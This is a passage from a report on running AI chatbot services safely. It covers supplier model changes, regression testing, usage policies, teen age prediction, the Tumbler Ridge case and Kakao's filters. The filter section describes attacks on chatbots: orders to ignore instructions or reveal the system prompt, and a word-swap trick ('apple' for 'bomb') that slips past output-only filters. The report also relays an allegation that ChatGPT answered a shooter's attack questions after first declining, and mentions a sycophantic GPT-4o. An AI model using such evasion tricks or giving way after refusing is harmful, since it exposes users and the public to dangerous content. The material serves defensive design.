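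The participants do not seem to have published a notice guideline since. The forum's data and AI group planned to adapt its 2023 transparency principles for search and recommendations to generative AI, check whether companies follow them, and publish a casebook by the end of the year. In September the debate turned to whether parliament should regulate platforms. *온플법 재점화 속 "AI 시대 플랫폼 정책, 사전규제보다 자율규제로"* (변상근, 2026) describes a seminar where speakers from industry and academia argued for self-regulation, and a published notice period would strengthen their case.

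### What a platform can do for itself

The easiest defence is to request a fixed version of the model instead of its general name. This stops the supplier from moving the platform to a new model unannounced, but the supplier can still change the filters around it. Fixed versions also expire, and the retirement notice can be unclear. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether the company was retiring only the dated version of GPT-5 mini or the general name as well. OpenAI's schedule now lists both.

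Hosts may also redirect requests to a different model. Databricks announced that it would send requests for Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 19 November 2026. It does this only if the new model costs the same and is backwards compatible, so the customer's software should keep working, but the new model may still respond differently to a frightened teenager.

The platform can look for such changes with regression tests, which rerun a fixed set of questions to check whether the answers have got worse. Suppose it sends 2,000 test messages every night and normally gets 20 bad answers. If it sets an alarm to go off at 35 bad answers, chance alone will trigger it about once every two years. If the supplier then changes a filter and the failure rate doubles, the alarm has about a four in five chance of going off on the first night. The platform should keep most of the questions private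 and replace some regularly, so that no supplier can tune a model to them.

Regression tests can reveal a problem with a model, but the platform also needs a substitute that has already passed its review, with its own system prompt and filter settings. In June, another Claude model would have been enough, because Anthropic's other models kept working. Cursor needed a model from a different supplier. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would add computing power for Claude models in Cursor, according to a wire report carried by Euronext. A platform with 40 million users shouldn't count on such an offer. If a big supplier fails, its other customers will be looking for spare capacity at the same time, so it is worth reserving some in advance.

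Digital Today reported that the June suspension renewed companies' interest in open models they can run themselves. A supplier can't switch off a copy the platform already has, but the platform then has to provide the computers, filters and monitoring itself, which is demanding for a small safety team.

A contract can give a platform time to respond to a supplier's changes. *빅테크 AI, 기업 페널티 보장하고 개인은 방치하나* (박종진, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud negotiate service-level agreements with business customers case by case. These agreements usually deal with uptime, but answers can get worse while the service stays up. A platform should also ask for notice of changes to filters and routing, enough time to finish its own review, and a same-day explanation of emergency changes. It also needs written permission to run safety tests, especially if, like NAVER, it develops models that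 compete with the supplier's. European law offers little help if the supplier stops providing the model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026), the EU's rules on switching cloud providers protect only customers who choose to leave.

Finally, the platform needs a record of which model answered which request. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) call for companies to keep evidence linking model versions to deployed systems, and to allow for a new assessment when they deploy a new model. For each answer, the log should include the version the platform requested, the version the supplier reported, any switch to another model, and the platform's own prompt and filter versions. It doesn't need to include the message itself. The supplier may report the wrong version,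 and the platform can't check, but if users start complaining about dangerous advice, the log will show whether the answers were all logged under one version.

### Two weeks' notice

Suppose the operator of the chatbot from the diet example rents Model C, one of its four models. The operator chose Model C while it was still a preview because it handled conversations about self-harm best. One Monday, the supplier writes that it will withdraw the model in 14 days.

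On the first day, an engineer searches the log and finds that Model C answers only 6% of messages, but these include almost all the ones the service flags for self-harm. The chat team had forgotten that Model C also writes the summaries that the memory feature stores. The operator freezes all other changes to the service, so that any difference in the tests will come from the new model.

One candidate is the supplier's newer model, which the supplier recommends but the operator has never tested. The other is a substitute from a different company, which the operator tests every three months. Nine of the 33 configurations chosen before launch involve Model C, so the team runs those nine on both candidates and on Model C, with 1,000 conversations each. It adds 1,000 conversations about self-harm. The testing takes until Friday.

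| Bad answers per 1,000 conversations | Model C | Recommended model | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 10 | 7 | 12 |
| Korean-speaking teenagers using memory | 3 | 24 | 4 |

The recommended model looks better on self-harm, but the gap of 7 to 12 could easily be chance, unlike the gap of 24 to 4. The team reads the 24 bad answers and finds that the new model's summaries drop details such as skipped lunches, so the chatbot later hands out calorie targets. A better instruction might fix this, but the team would have to write it and test again with ten days left, so it proposes the substitute.

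The reviewers meet the following Tuesday. They notice that 1,000 test conversations are too few to rule out a self-harm failure rate twice as high as Model C's. They approve the substitute on the condition that trained staff read a sample of its self-harm conversations every day for a month and that the team keeps testing the recommended model with a new instruction. They record the exact version they approved.

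That leaves five days for a staged release, too few to reveal rare harms. On the last day the operator also loses the ability to roll back, because Model C no longer exists. If the substitute performs badly, the operator can answer flagged messages with a fixed reply that includes a helpline number, and turn memory off. With 90 minutes' notice, as in June, the operator would have had to switch to the substitute immediately, relying on the substitute's last quarterly test, or go directly to the fixed reply.

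### The supplier's reasons

Suppliers have reasons to withdraw old models quickly. Anthropic says it retires them to free capacity for new ones, and its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also cites the cost and complexity of keeping them available. OpenAI told developers in an email, copied in the forum post *Deprecation notice*, that it wanted to improve reliability and simplify the choice of models. An old model can also be more dangerous than its replacement, and a longer notice period would have kept the sycophantic GPT-4o in ChatGPT for longer.

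Speed matters even more for safeguards. If a supplier had to give 60 days' notice before changing a filter, attackers could exploit a known weakness throughout that time. For the most severe bypasses, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms how serious they are.

Full disclosure could also help attackers, since publishing the exact rule in a new filter would show them what to avoid. Anthropic's proposed scale for the severity of a bypass includes how easily someone can find the technique, so a detailed public explanation could raise the severity rating of the same flaw. Disclosing routing rules and computing budgets would also show competitors how a company keeps its costs down. Abraham and Bucknall expect suppliers to resist their proposal because it would add costs, invite audits and reduce their freedom to make changes.

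These are good arguments against publishing the full technical details, but a platform only needs to know which component changed, when, and what kinds of requests the change is likely to affect. An attacker gains little from this information, since anyone with an account can discover a new filter by sending it messages. The supplier could fix an urgent vulnerability at once and tell its business customers in confidence the same day, so that they could run their regression tests that night.

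## Operating policy on who may use a service and for what

A platform needs written permission to run safety tests on a rented model partly because the supplier's rules may forbid them. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "unsolicited safety testing", along with threats, fraud and weapons development, but allow "model evaluation and benchmarking". A customer that sends an OpenAI model 2,000 test messages a night, some of them about self-harm, could reasonably be unsure whether it is doing banned testing or permitted evaluation.

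A service's operating policy sets out who may use the service, what they may use it for, and what the company does when someone breaks these rules.

### From forbidden uses to the police

OpenAI forbids some uses outright, such as sexualising children, and attaches conditions to others. Users may not automate high-stakes decisions about credit, housing or jobs without human review, and police forces need the company's approval. The payment app feature that estimates whether a bank would lend to someone is as hard to classify under these rules as it was in NAVER's matrix. The feature doesn't make the lending decision, but a low estimate may stop that person from applying.

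The company then has to find violations. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists user reports and automated tools, including classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. A chatbot depends on automated tools more than a messaging app does, because a private conversation with a chatbot has no second person who could report it.

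Trained staff read messages that the tools flag for possible violence. A novelist's murder scene and a real threat can contain the same words, so reviewers also look at the surrounding messages and the person's behaviour over time. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), reviewers can dismiss a case, find a violation or pass it on for closer study.

OpenAI typically starts by warning the user or blocking the answer, and it may stop the person from sharing the chat. It can escalate to suspending the account temporarily or closing it. The penalty depends partly on the severity of the violation and the user's record. Someone who uploads child abuse images can expect an immediate ban, and OpenAI reports apparent cases to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

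A company that screens millions of conversations will punish some innocent people, so it also needs an appeal process. OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* (2026) sets a target of 10 business days for most reviews, and the company promises to reverse its decision if an appeal succeeds. But it says only that it "may" tell users its reasons, and a decision is hard to contest without them. NAVER's *User Protection Policy* (2025) gives users more ways to pursue a complaint. If the team that runs a service responds poorly, a separate department can make it reconsider, and an unresolved dispute can go to an outside body.

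In a few cases, OpenAI contacts someone other than the user. It notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". When the danger is suicide, ChatGPT points people to helplines and, in the most serious cases, tells them to seek emergency help. OpenAI can also alert a teenager's parent, or a "trusted contact" whom an adult user has chosen.

### One rule, three working versions

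OpenAI forbids people to use its services for "promoting unhealthy dieting or exercise behavior to minors". Read literally, this rule applies to an influencer who has ChatGPT write crash-diet posts for teenagers. A fifteen-year-old who wants to lose five kilos isn't promoting anything, so the rule protects her only if the company turns it into instructions for its own systems and staff. The wording in this table is invented.

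| Form of the rule | Example | How it can drift |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Nobody may promote unhealthy dieting to minors | Lawyers rewrite it on a fixed date |
| Instruction to the model | Give teenagers no calorie targets | A new model follows the instruction less strictly |
| Filter setting | Block answers to teenagers that score above 0.8 for disordered eating | Engineers raise the score after complaints about blocked recipes |
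| Reviewer's guideline | Alert a linked parent after repeated signs of disordered eating | Staff keep working from old examples |

Suppose the company extends its rule from diets to extreme exercise. Lawyers publish the new text on Monday, and engineers add a line to the system prompt on Tuesday. The filter was trained on conversations about skipped meals, so it lets through a plan for three hours of running a day until someone retrains it weeks later. The reviewers' guideline still covers only food, so they dismiss the few cases that reach them. For those weeks, the company unintentionally relies on the model alone to enforce the new rule.

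OpenAI announced its latest policy changes on 21 October, a month before they took effect, which gives the people responsible for each version of the policy time to update it. For its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI also took difficult conversations from real use and tested whether the model's answers broke the written policy. In August 2026 it added the first tests against its standards for teenagers. But testing the model's answers can't show whether the filter and the reviewers apply the same rule.

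A company could use one set of borderline conversations to check whether its model, filter and reviewers apply a rule as the people who wrote it intended. Suppose those people would stop 100 of 200 sample conversations. If the model declines 90 of those 100, the filter blocks 60 and the reviewers would act on 75, the company knows to start with the filter, which misses the most.

### How OpenAI decides who is a teenager

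Age rules are hard to enforce because people can lie about their age. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically moves users to a teen version of ChatGPT if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18.

A separate model estimates the user's age. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), it uses the stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the account is usually active and patterns of use. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics people talk about. The model would probably estimate a young age for someone who is usually active at four in the afternoon and asks about algebra homework, but that person could be a maths teacher.

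OpenAI's age prediction can override the birth date given at sign-up, and it can change later, so an adult may lose the adult version after months of using it. When OpenAI isn't confident about a user's age, it chooses the safer teenage version. On a strict reading, that would put every new account in the teenage version, since there is no usage to base a prediction on yet. OpenAI does not explain how much usage a confident prediction requires.

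Age checks also let a company relax its rules for adults. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* links the need for age checks to OpenAI's plan to let verified adults generate erotica. A teenager mistaken for an adult would also get the looser rules.

The two versions differ in more than the topics they block. This table draws on the August launch, the help pages and OpenAI's *청소년을 위한 안전 보호 장치*, a Korean guide for parents.

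| | Adults | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | General safety rules | Extra limits on gore, risky challenges, unhealthy dieting and body shaming |
| Roleplay | General safety rules | Limits on sexual, romantic and violent roleplay |
| Emotional tone | General safety rules | No romantic language, encouragement of dependence or claims to have feelings |
| Homework | Study mode is optional | Reminders steer users who seek a shortcut towards study mode |
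| Advertising | Possible on the free and Go plans | None |
| Alerts | The user may name a trusted contact | A linked parent may get safety notices |

Teenagers also get more frequent reminders to take a break. All the special protections end at once when OpenAI concludes that a user has turned 18, although turning 18 does not make a lonely user less lonely.

The limits on emotional tone are the most ambitious and depend heavily on the model. Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide* reports that OpenAI's rules require the model to avoid "first-person intimacy" with teenagers. A filter can detect a sexual scene fairly easily, but encouragement of dependence may build up over weeks of messages that each look kind. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, an article for the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, Torney and Radesky welcome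 a distinct experience for minors but ask for evidence that the protections work.

### What parents can control

OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025. At the time, it was facing a lawsuit from the family of a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). A parent and a teenager link their accounts by invitation. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* shows that limits on sensitive content are on by default, but so are voice, image generation and permission to use the teenager's conversations to improve OpenAI's models. Quiet hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, are off by default. A parent who links the accounts and changes no settings gets safety notices but few new limits.

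Parents cannot read the conversations. They may get a notice if trained reviewers find a serious concern about self-harm or disordered eating, so repeated remarks about skipped lunches could lead to one. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also told parents when it closes a linked account over violence, according to its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). An update to OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish announcement of the controls, excludes fiction, gaming and general anger from these alerts. The notices about eating cover ordinary chats but not ChatGPT's Work mode, so a conversation moved there loses this protection.

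Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, which stops the notices, though OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does it. A teenager in trouble may well unlink to avoid the notices. But a child with a violent or controlling parent needs that option, and the message about unlinking gives a caring parent a reason to ask what is going on. The bigger gap is that OpenAI sends no such notices if the parents never link an account.

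### When the age estimate is wrong

Suppose a service has 40 million users, of whom 4 million are minors. Its age prediction identifies 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The 400,000 minors it misses would get the adult version. The teenage version would go to 3.6 million minors and 1.8 million adults, so a third of its users would be adults.

A detection rate of 90% can also make the prediction look better than it is. If 3 million of the 4 million minors gave their real age at sign-up, the company didn't need to predict their ages. To reach 90% overall, the model has to find only 600,000 of the other million, so it could miss 40% of the minors who lied. Repeated predictions add errors. If a monthly check wrongly moved 1% of adults out of the adult version each time, and the errors were independent, about 11% of adults would be moved at least once in a year.

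OpenAI gives no error rates in its explanations of age prediction. Press reports say its system classified about 12% of minors as adults, close to the 10% assumed here.

The operator can catch more minors by acting on weaker evidence, but it will also restrict more adults. If detection rose to 97% and false alarms to 15%, the service would protect another 280,000 minors and restrict another 3.6 million adults, about 13 for each extra minor. Whether that is worth it depends on the restriction. An adult loses little if the chatbot adds a helpline number or avoids calorie targets, but much more if she can't use a feature she pays for. It would make sense to apply the mild protections on weak evidence and the more restrictive ones only on strong evidence, instead of switching people between separate adult and minor versions.

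Adults whom OpenAI wrongly restricts can prove their age through another company, Persona, which asks for a live selfie or a photo of an official identity document. In Italy, it may ask for both. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops running age predictions on that account.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults stuck in the teenage version, some of whom saw the age check as an invasion of privacy. If a third of the 1.8 million adults in the example verified their age, 600,000 people would have to show their face or identity documents to correct a mistake they didn't make, and 1.2 million would stay restricted. In January OpenAI promised that wrongly restricted users would "always" have a fast and simple way to confirm their age. It now says on its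 help page that verification isn't available to every account, though any adult moved to the teenage version by an updated prediction can use it.

Appeals can correct the error of placing an adult in the teenage version, but not that of placing a minor in the adult version, because the minor has good reason not to report it. A company that tunes its system in response to complaints will therefore restrict fewer adults and miss more minors, unless it separately measures how many it misses.

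### Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI, where people talk with invented characters, went further than special settings. A 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of its characters, and his mother sued the company that October. Other families also sued, and in September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission asked Character.AI and six other companies how they protected children.

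On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and gradually lower that limit. They could still use the characters to make things such as videos and stories. The company cited questions from the press and regulators, including whether open-ended chat might affect teenagers even if content controls worked perfectly.

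Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said in 2025 that social AI companions "are designed to create emotional attachment and dependency", according to Axios. If he is right, better filters can't solve the problem, because the harm comes from the relationship and no single message needs to break a rule. OpenAI compares keeping teenagers away from AI to telling an earlier generation to avoid the internet. They can both be right, Steyer about apps that offer attachment and OpenAI about tools that explain homework. The hard case is a general chatbot that a teenager uses for both homework and company. OpenAI handles this case with instructions about emotional tone, while Character.AI removed open-ended chat for teenagers.

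Character.AI's approach also depends on knowing who is a minor, and the company's bankruptcy shows another consequence of misjudging a user's age. Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that the service would continue and that user data would be transferred with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. The new owner would presumably still receive the private conversations of a teenager who had passed as an adult.

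### The Tumbler Ridge case

In February 2026 an eighteen-year-old killed eight people, five of them students, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to alert the police. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy* (Osman, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that employees had considered contacting Canadian police.

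OpenAI later changed its threshold with advice from specialists in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. The company still looks for an imminent and credible risk, but a case can now qualify even if the user never mentions the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account under the new criteria.

In a letter dated 26 February, O'Leary placed the work with the specialists "several months ago", so the new criteria may have existed before the shooting. If OpenAI had applied them to accounts it had already banned for violence, it might have reported this one in time. Nobody can know whether the police would then have prevented the attack. A new threshold affects old cases only if someone reviews them again, just as an addition to NAVER's list of risks does little for a service unless someone regrades it.

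The Canadian government drew the same conclusion. In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Solomon said the company would do so, but a spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

The ban also failed to keep the user out. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company found her second account only after her name became public. It reported the account to the police and promised to improve the system. Banning a user without referring them to the police can leave a company knowing less about them, because if they return unnoticed, their new account has no record of past violations.

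In September the magazine Mother Jones alleged that ChatGPT had answered the Tumbler Ridge shooter's questions about carrying out an attack after first declining. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) notes that the magazine did not describe its sources and that OpenAI did not immediately respond. If the account is accurate, OpenAI enforced its rule against violence very inconsistently, because the model continued the kind of conversation that reviewers treated as grounds for a ban.

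British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California over its failure to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), and survivors are suing as well. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, points out that limits on access, such as stricter age rules, do not settle what a company must do once it detects alarming behaviour from a user of any age.

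### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. If they expect the company to call the police, those who most need help may stop asking for it. Some privacy experts in Canada also object to requiring companies to monitor and report private conversations, which police would normally need a court's permission to read.

A lower threshold also means more reports about people who would never hurt anyone. Suppose 40 of a service's 40 million users are planning an attack. A strict threshold flags half of them and one in 200,000 of the other users, which produces 20 correct referrals and 200 mistaken ones. A loose threshold flags 90% of them and one in 10,000 of the others, which produces 36 correct referrals and 4,000 mistaken ones. With the loose threshold, the company would report 16 more attackers and 3,800 more innocent people, some of whom would meet armed police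 during a mental health crisis.

Supporters of referral can reply that not telling the police does not restore anyone's privacy. OpenAI already scans conversations, and by June 2025 its staff had read these conversations and judged them serious enough for a ban. Reporting that one person to the police would have done very little harm to other users. Therapists depend on trust at least as much as chatbots do, and in many places they have a legal duty to act when a patient seriously threatens someone.

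This reply is convincing for cases that reviewers have already read and found dangerous. It is a much weaker reason to flag more conversations, because each extra flag can lead a stranger to read a private chat. An operator can make reviewers readier to refer serious cases without changing the filter's threshold. It could also publish how many people it reports and how many of those reports the police find credible. O'Leary promised further work on transparency about referrals, but gave no figures.

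### KakaoTalk's enforcement figures

Kakao has published enforcement data for its messenger, KakaoTalk, since 2024. The data cover what people write to each other, not an AI system's answers, but they show what an operator can disclose about its rules. The figures below are for the first half of 2026 and come from Kakao's *Open Chat*, which covers chatrooms that anyone can view or join, and its *Posts and Comments*.

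| Area | Accounts restricted | Largest category | Handled within an hour | Acted on before a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Chat messages, boards and voice rooms | 265,336 | Abuse and hate, 39.2% | 98.8% | Relies on reports |
| Open Chat covers, profiles and posts | 183,517 | Sexual content, 59.4% | 89.4% | 93.5% |
| Personal profiles and related posts | 65,280 | Fraud and impersonation, 67.3% | 82.2% | Relies on reports |
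| Short-form posts and comments | 69,638 | Abuse and hate, 84.9% | 92.2% | 94.9% |

The Open Chat total fell 4.6% from the previous half-year, to about 450,000. The total for posts and comments rose 64.5%, to about 135,000, but Kakao did not start enforcement for short-form content until September 2025, so the data for the earlier period was incomplete.

Kakao gives the most information about how its own rules affect its figures. Restrictions for illegal goods and services in Open Chat messages, boards and voice rooms rose by 322.1%. Kakao attributes this partly to a real increase and partly to more detailed criteria for content such as forged documents and moneylending advertisements. It also moved illegal trading of cryptoassets into this category from another one. Because part of the rise came from changes to the reviewers' guidelines, the percentage does not measure how much crime on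 the service grew.

Kakao presents 93.5% as the share of harmful content that its systems caught before users reported it, but it calculates that share only from content it acted on. The figure could be the same even if Kakao missed half of all harmful profiles. The handling times also cover only content that Kakao judged to be a violation, so they leave out reports it wrongly rejected.

Kakao's totals probably include some innocent people, because it temporarily restricts accounts that collect many reports and acknowledges that users have abused this to get others restricted. Restricted users can appeal, but Kakao doesn't publish how many do or how many succeed. For Open Chat covers and profiles, the total combines people who lost access to all of KakaoTalk with people whose content Kakao only hid from search. Kakao also doesn't publish the number of active accounts or messages, so nobody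 can work out how common violations are.

A chatbot operator could produce similar tables from its own records, but private conversations have no other participants to report what its tools miss. It could still publish how many bans it reversed on appeal, how many adults it released from the teenage version, and an estimate of how many minors remained in the adult version.

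## Filtering, measuring harm and responding to incidents in a live service

Operators rely heavily on filters to find problems in private chats. In May 2025, Kakao released three filters it had built, called Kanana Safeguard, for anyone to use, so outsiders can examine them more closely than most companies' filters.

### What Kakao's three filters look for

The main filter, also called Kanana Safeguard, checks a user's message and the chatbot's answer, if there is one, for seven kinds of harm: hate, bullying, sexual content, crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and misinformation. In an example from Kakao's *AI's self-protection system*, a user asks how to steal a friend's belongings. The filter should mark the exchange unsafe if the chatbot explains how, and safe if the chatbot declines or replies that stealing betrays people's trust.

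Kanana Safeguard-Siren checks only the user's message. It flags requests that raise legal or policy questions, such as those involving personal data, copyrighted work, age-restricted subjects, or matters that need a doctor or lawyer. If someone with a cut hand asks whether soju will disinfect it, Siren flags the question because a wrong answer could hurt them. Kanana Safeguard-Prompt checks for attacks on the chatbot, such as an order to ignore its instructions or reveal its system prompt.

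An operator needs to filter both the user's messages and the chatbot's answers. A user can tell a chatbot to write "apple" wherever it means "bomb", and a filter that checks only the answer will miss the dangerous content. A filter on the input would detect the instruction to swap the words. But an innocent question can also get a dangerous answer, which only an output filter can catch. Using both filters takes three model runs per message instead of one, so Kakao kept its filters small. Output filtering is harder when a chatbot shows its answers word by word, because the operator must either check unfinished answers or make users wait.

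Kakao warns that a verdict of "safe" means only that the filter found nothing on its list. The filter also does not take account of context across several turns, according to *Kanana Safeguard 8B*, a summary by Featherless, a company that hosts the model. The fifteen-year-old with the diet question could mention skipped lunches on Monday and ask for a very light menu on Friday, and each message might pass because it looks harmless on its own.

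### Thresholds and published accuracy

Lowering a filter's threshold (the score at which it acts) improves its recall, the share of harmful messages it catches, but reduces its precision, the share of its flags that are right.

Kakao chose high precision when it launched the Prompt filter because it thought blocking ordinary messages would do more damage than letting some attacks through, since the main filter could still check the chatbot's answer. It planned to improve recall through updates. By contrast, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that the company was adjusting its thresholds because a classifier had underestimated the severity of some content and let it through.

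Developers who use Kakao's filters may not get a score they can use to adjust how strict the filters are. Mozilla.ai's developer page *Kanana Safeguard* says that the company's software passes on only a one-word verdict, without a probability. To make a filter stricter, a developer would have to run the model directly and read the probability it gives to each possible verdict.

When Kakao (2025) released the filters, it said they had higher F1 scores on Korean text than leading foreign filters, but gave no numbers. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), and a perfect filter scores 1. Featherless lists an F1 of 0.946 for the main filter on Kakao's own test data. Featherless' *Kanana Safeguard-Siren* lists 0.926 for Siren, compared with 0.862 for GPT-4o and 0.692 for Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter.

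*ksafeguard-8b* describes a filter that MarkrAI, a rival developer, trained from one of Kakao's language models to block fewer harmless messages. One example is a question about where to find good *mayak gimbap*, a popular snack whose name means "drug gimbap". A filter that reacts to the word "drug" will block the question. MarkrAI has published its own benchmark for such mistakes, but both MarkrAI and Kakao had a reason to choose tests that favour their own products. An operator would do better to test both filters on a sample of its own traffic.

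### Why most alarms are false

Even a very good filter produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. The invented service with 40 million weekly users handles slightly more than 100 million messages a day. If 0.1% of 100 million messages are harmful, a filter that detects 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will catch 95,000 harmful messages and miss 5,000. It will also flag 999,000 of the 99.9 million harmless messages, so under 9% of its flags will be correct.

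Changing the threshold shifts the balance but does not remove the problem. The detection and false-alarm rates below are invented.

| Threshold | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 99,000 | 4,995,000 | 2% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 95,000 | 999,000 | 9% |
| High | 70% | 0.05% | 70,000 | 49,950 | 58% |

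For the same reason, a published F1 score is a poor guide to live performance unless the developer also gives the share of harmful messages in the test set. The filter with the middle threshold would score 0.97 on a test set in which half the messages are harmful but 0.16 on the 100 million live messages, even though its detection and false-alarm rates are the same in both.

Swanda and colleagues say low base rates are one reason why detecting attacks is harder in practice than in the laboratory. Customers accept very few false alarms, so operators have to set a high threshold for flagging messages and therefore miss more attacks. The researchers also know of no detection system that withstands attackers under all conditions. An operator therefore can't assume that the harmful messages it misses are a random selection, because some come from people who have studied the filter.

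### What to do with a flag

An operator that blocked every flagged message in the middle row would refuse almost a million harmless requests a day. Sending all 1,094,000 flags to staff would not work either, because reading them at 30 seconds each would take more than 9,000 hours, which is a day's work for about 1,140 people on eight-hour shifts.

A second, slower filter can check the flags before people read them. If it confirms 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones, it leaves about 140,000 flags, of which 64% are correct. About 146 people could read those in a day, and they would see 50,000 harmless private messages instead of a million. However, the two filters together miss 9,750 harmful messages, more than the first misses alone. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because if the first filter wrongly flags a harmless message, such as a novelist's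 murder scene, the second is likely to make the same mistake.

Since the second filter processes only about 1% of the traffic, the operator can use a larger model for it. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a suitable model, which takes a written policy and a message as input and reasons about whether the message breaks the policy. The operator can choose how much reasoning the model does. If the policy changes, the operator can give the model the new text the same day instead of waiting for a retrained filter.

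Operators can also use milder responses than blocking. OpenAI sends some sensitive conversations to safer models and has expanded access to crisis lines. A chatbot could ask what a message means, answer only the harmless part, or leave out quantities and instructions. A wrong flag then inconveniences the user very little, so the operator can set a lower threshold. The operator could switch to a more careful model at the low threshold in the table, send the message to the second filter at the middle one, and block the answer immediately at the high one.

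Even a gentle measure can be used too often. With the low threshold, about one message in 20 would trigger it. If the measure were a helpline link, people would see it under recipes and homework, and might have stopped noticing it by the time they needed it.

### Estimating how common a harm is

The 0.1% in the example was an assumption. A real operator has to estimate prevalence, which is the share of users, conversations or messages in which a harm or a warning sign occurs. The direct way is to have trained people read a random sample of messages. If the true rate were 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten harmful messages. That is too few for a precise estimate, because with ten cases the true rate could easily be half as high or nearly twice as high. To get within a tenth of the true rate with 95% confidence, the operator would need about 384,000 messages.

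Automatic labels are much cheaper, but the operator has to correct for their errors. If f is the share of messages that the filter flags, d its detection rate and a its false-alarm rate, the estimated prevalence is

p = (f − a) / (d − a)

In the example, the filter flags 1.094% of messages, so p = (0.01094 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.1%, which is correct. But if the operator had measured the false-alarm rate as 1.05% instead of 1%, the estimate would be 0.047%, less than half the true rate. Most tests of a filter would not detect an error that small.

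It is safer to have people read a random sample of the flagged messages and another of the rest. Two thousand flagged messages would contain about 174 harmful ones, enough for a decent estimate of what the filter catches. It is much harder to estimate what the filter misses, because only about five in every 100,000 unflagged messages are harmful. The operator can improve its chances of finding them by drawing more of the second sample from messages that scored just below the threshold and adjusting the estimate for that. People also have to keep checking the labels. Swanda and colleagues use regular human labelling partly to notice when automatic labels start to drift from human judgement.

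User reports are no use for estimating how common a harm is, because moving the report button to a more visible place can double the number of reports even if the amount of harm stays the same. Reports are still useful because a user may describe a kind of harm that nobody had thought to filter for.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. The percentages in this table come from its report *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column multiplies them by 800 million weekly users, the figure given in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

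| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, and searched real traffic for matches. The company calls the result an initial analysis and expects the numbers to change as its methods improve. It says such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can have a large effect. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in one message in 10,000, and at that rate, using the formula above, fewer than one in 100 flags from the example filter would be right. OpenAI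 gives no error rates for its own detection system and no range around the estimates, so a reader can't rule out that the 0.07% figure is really 0.03% or 0.15%.

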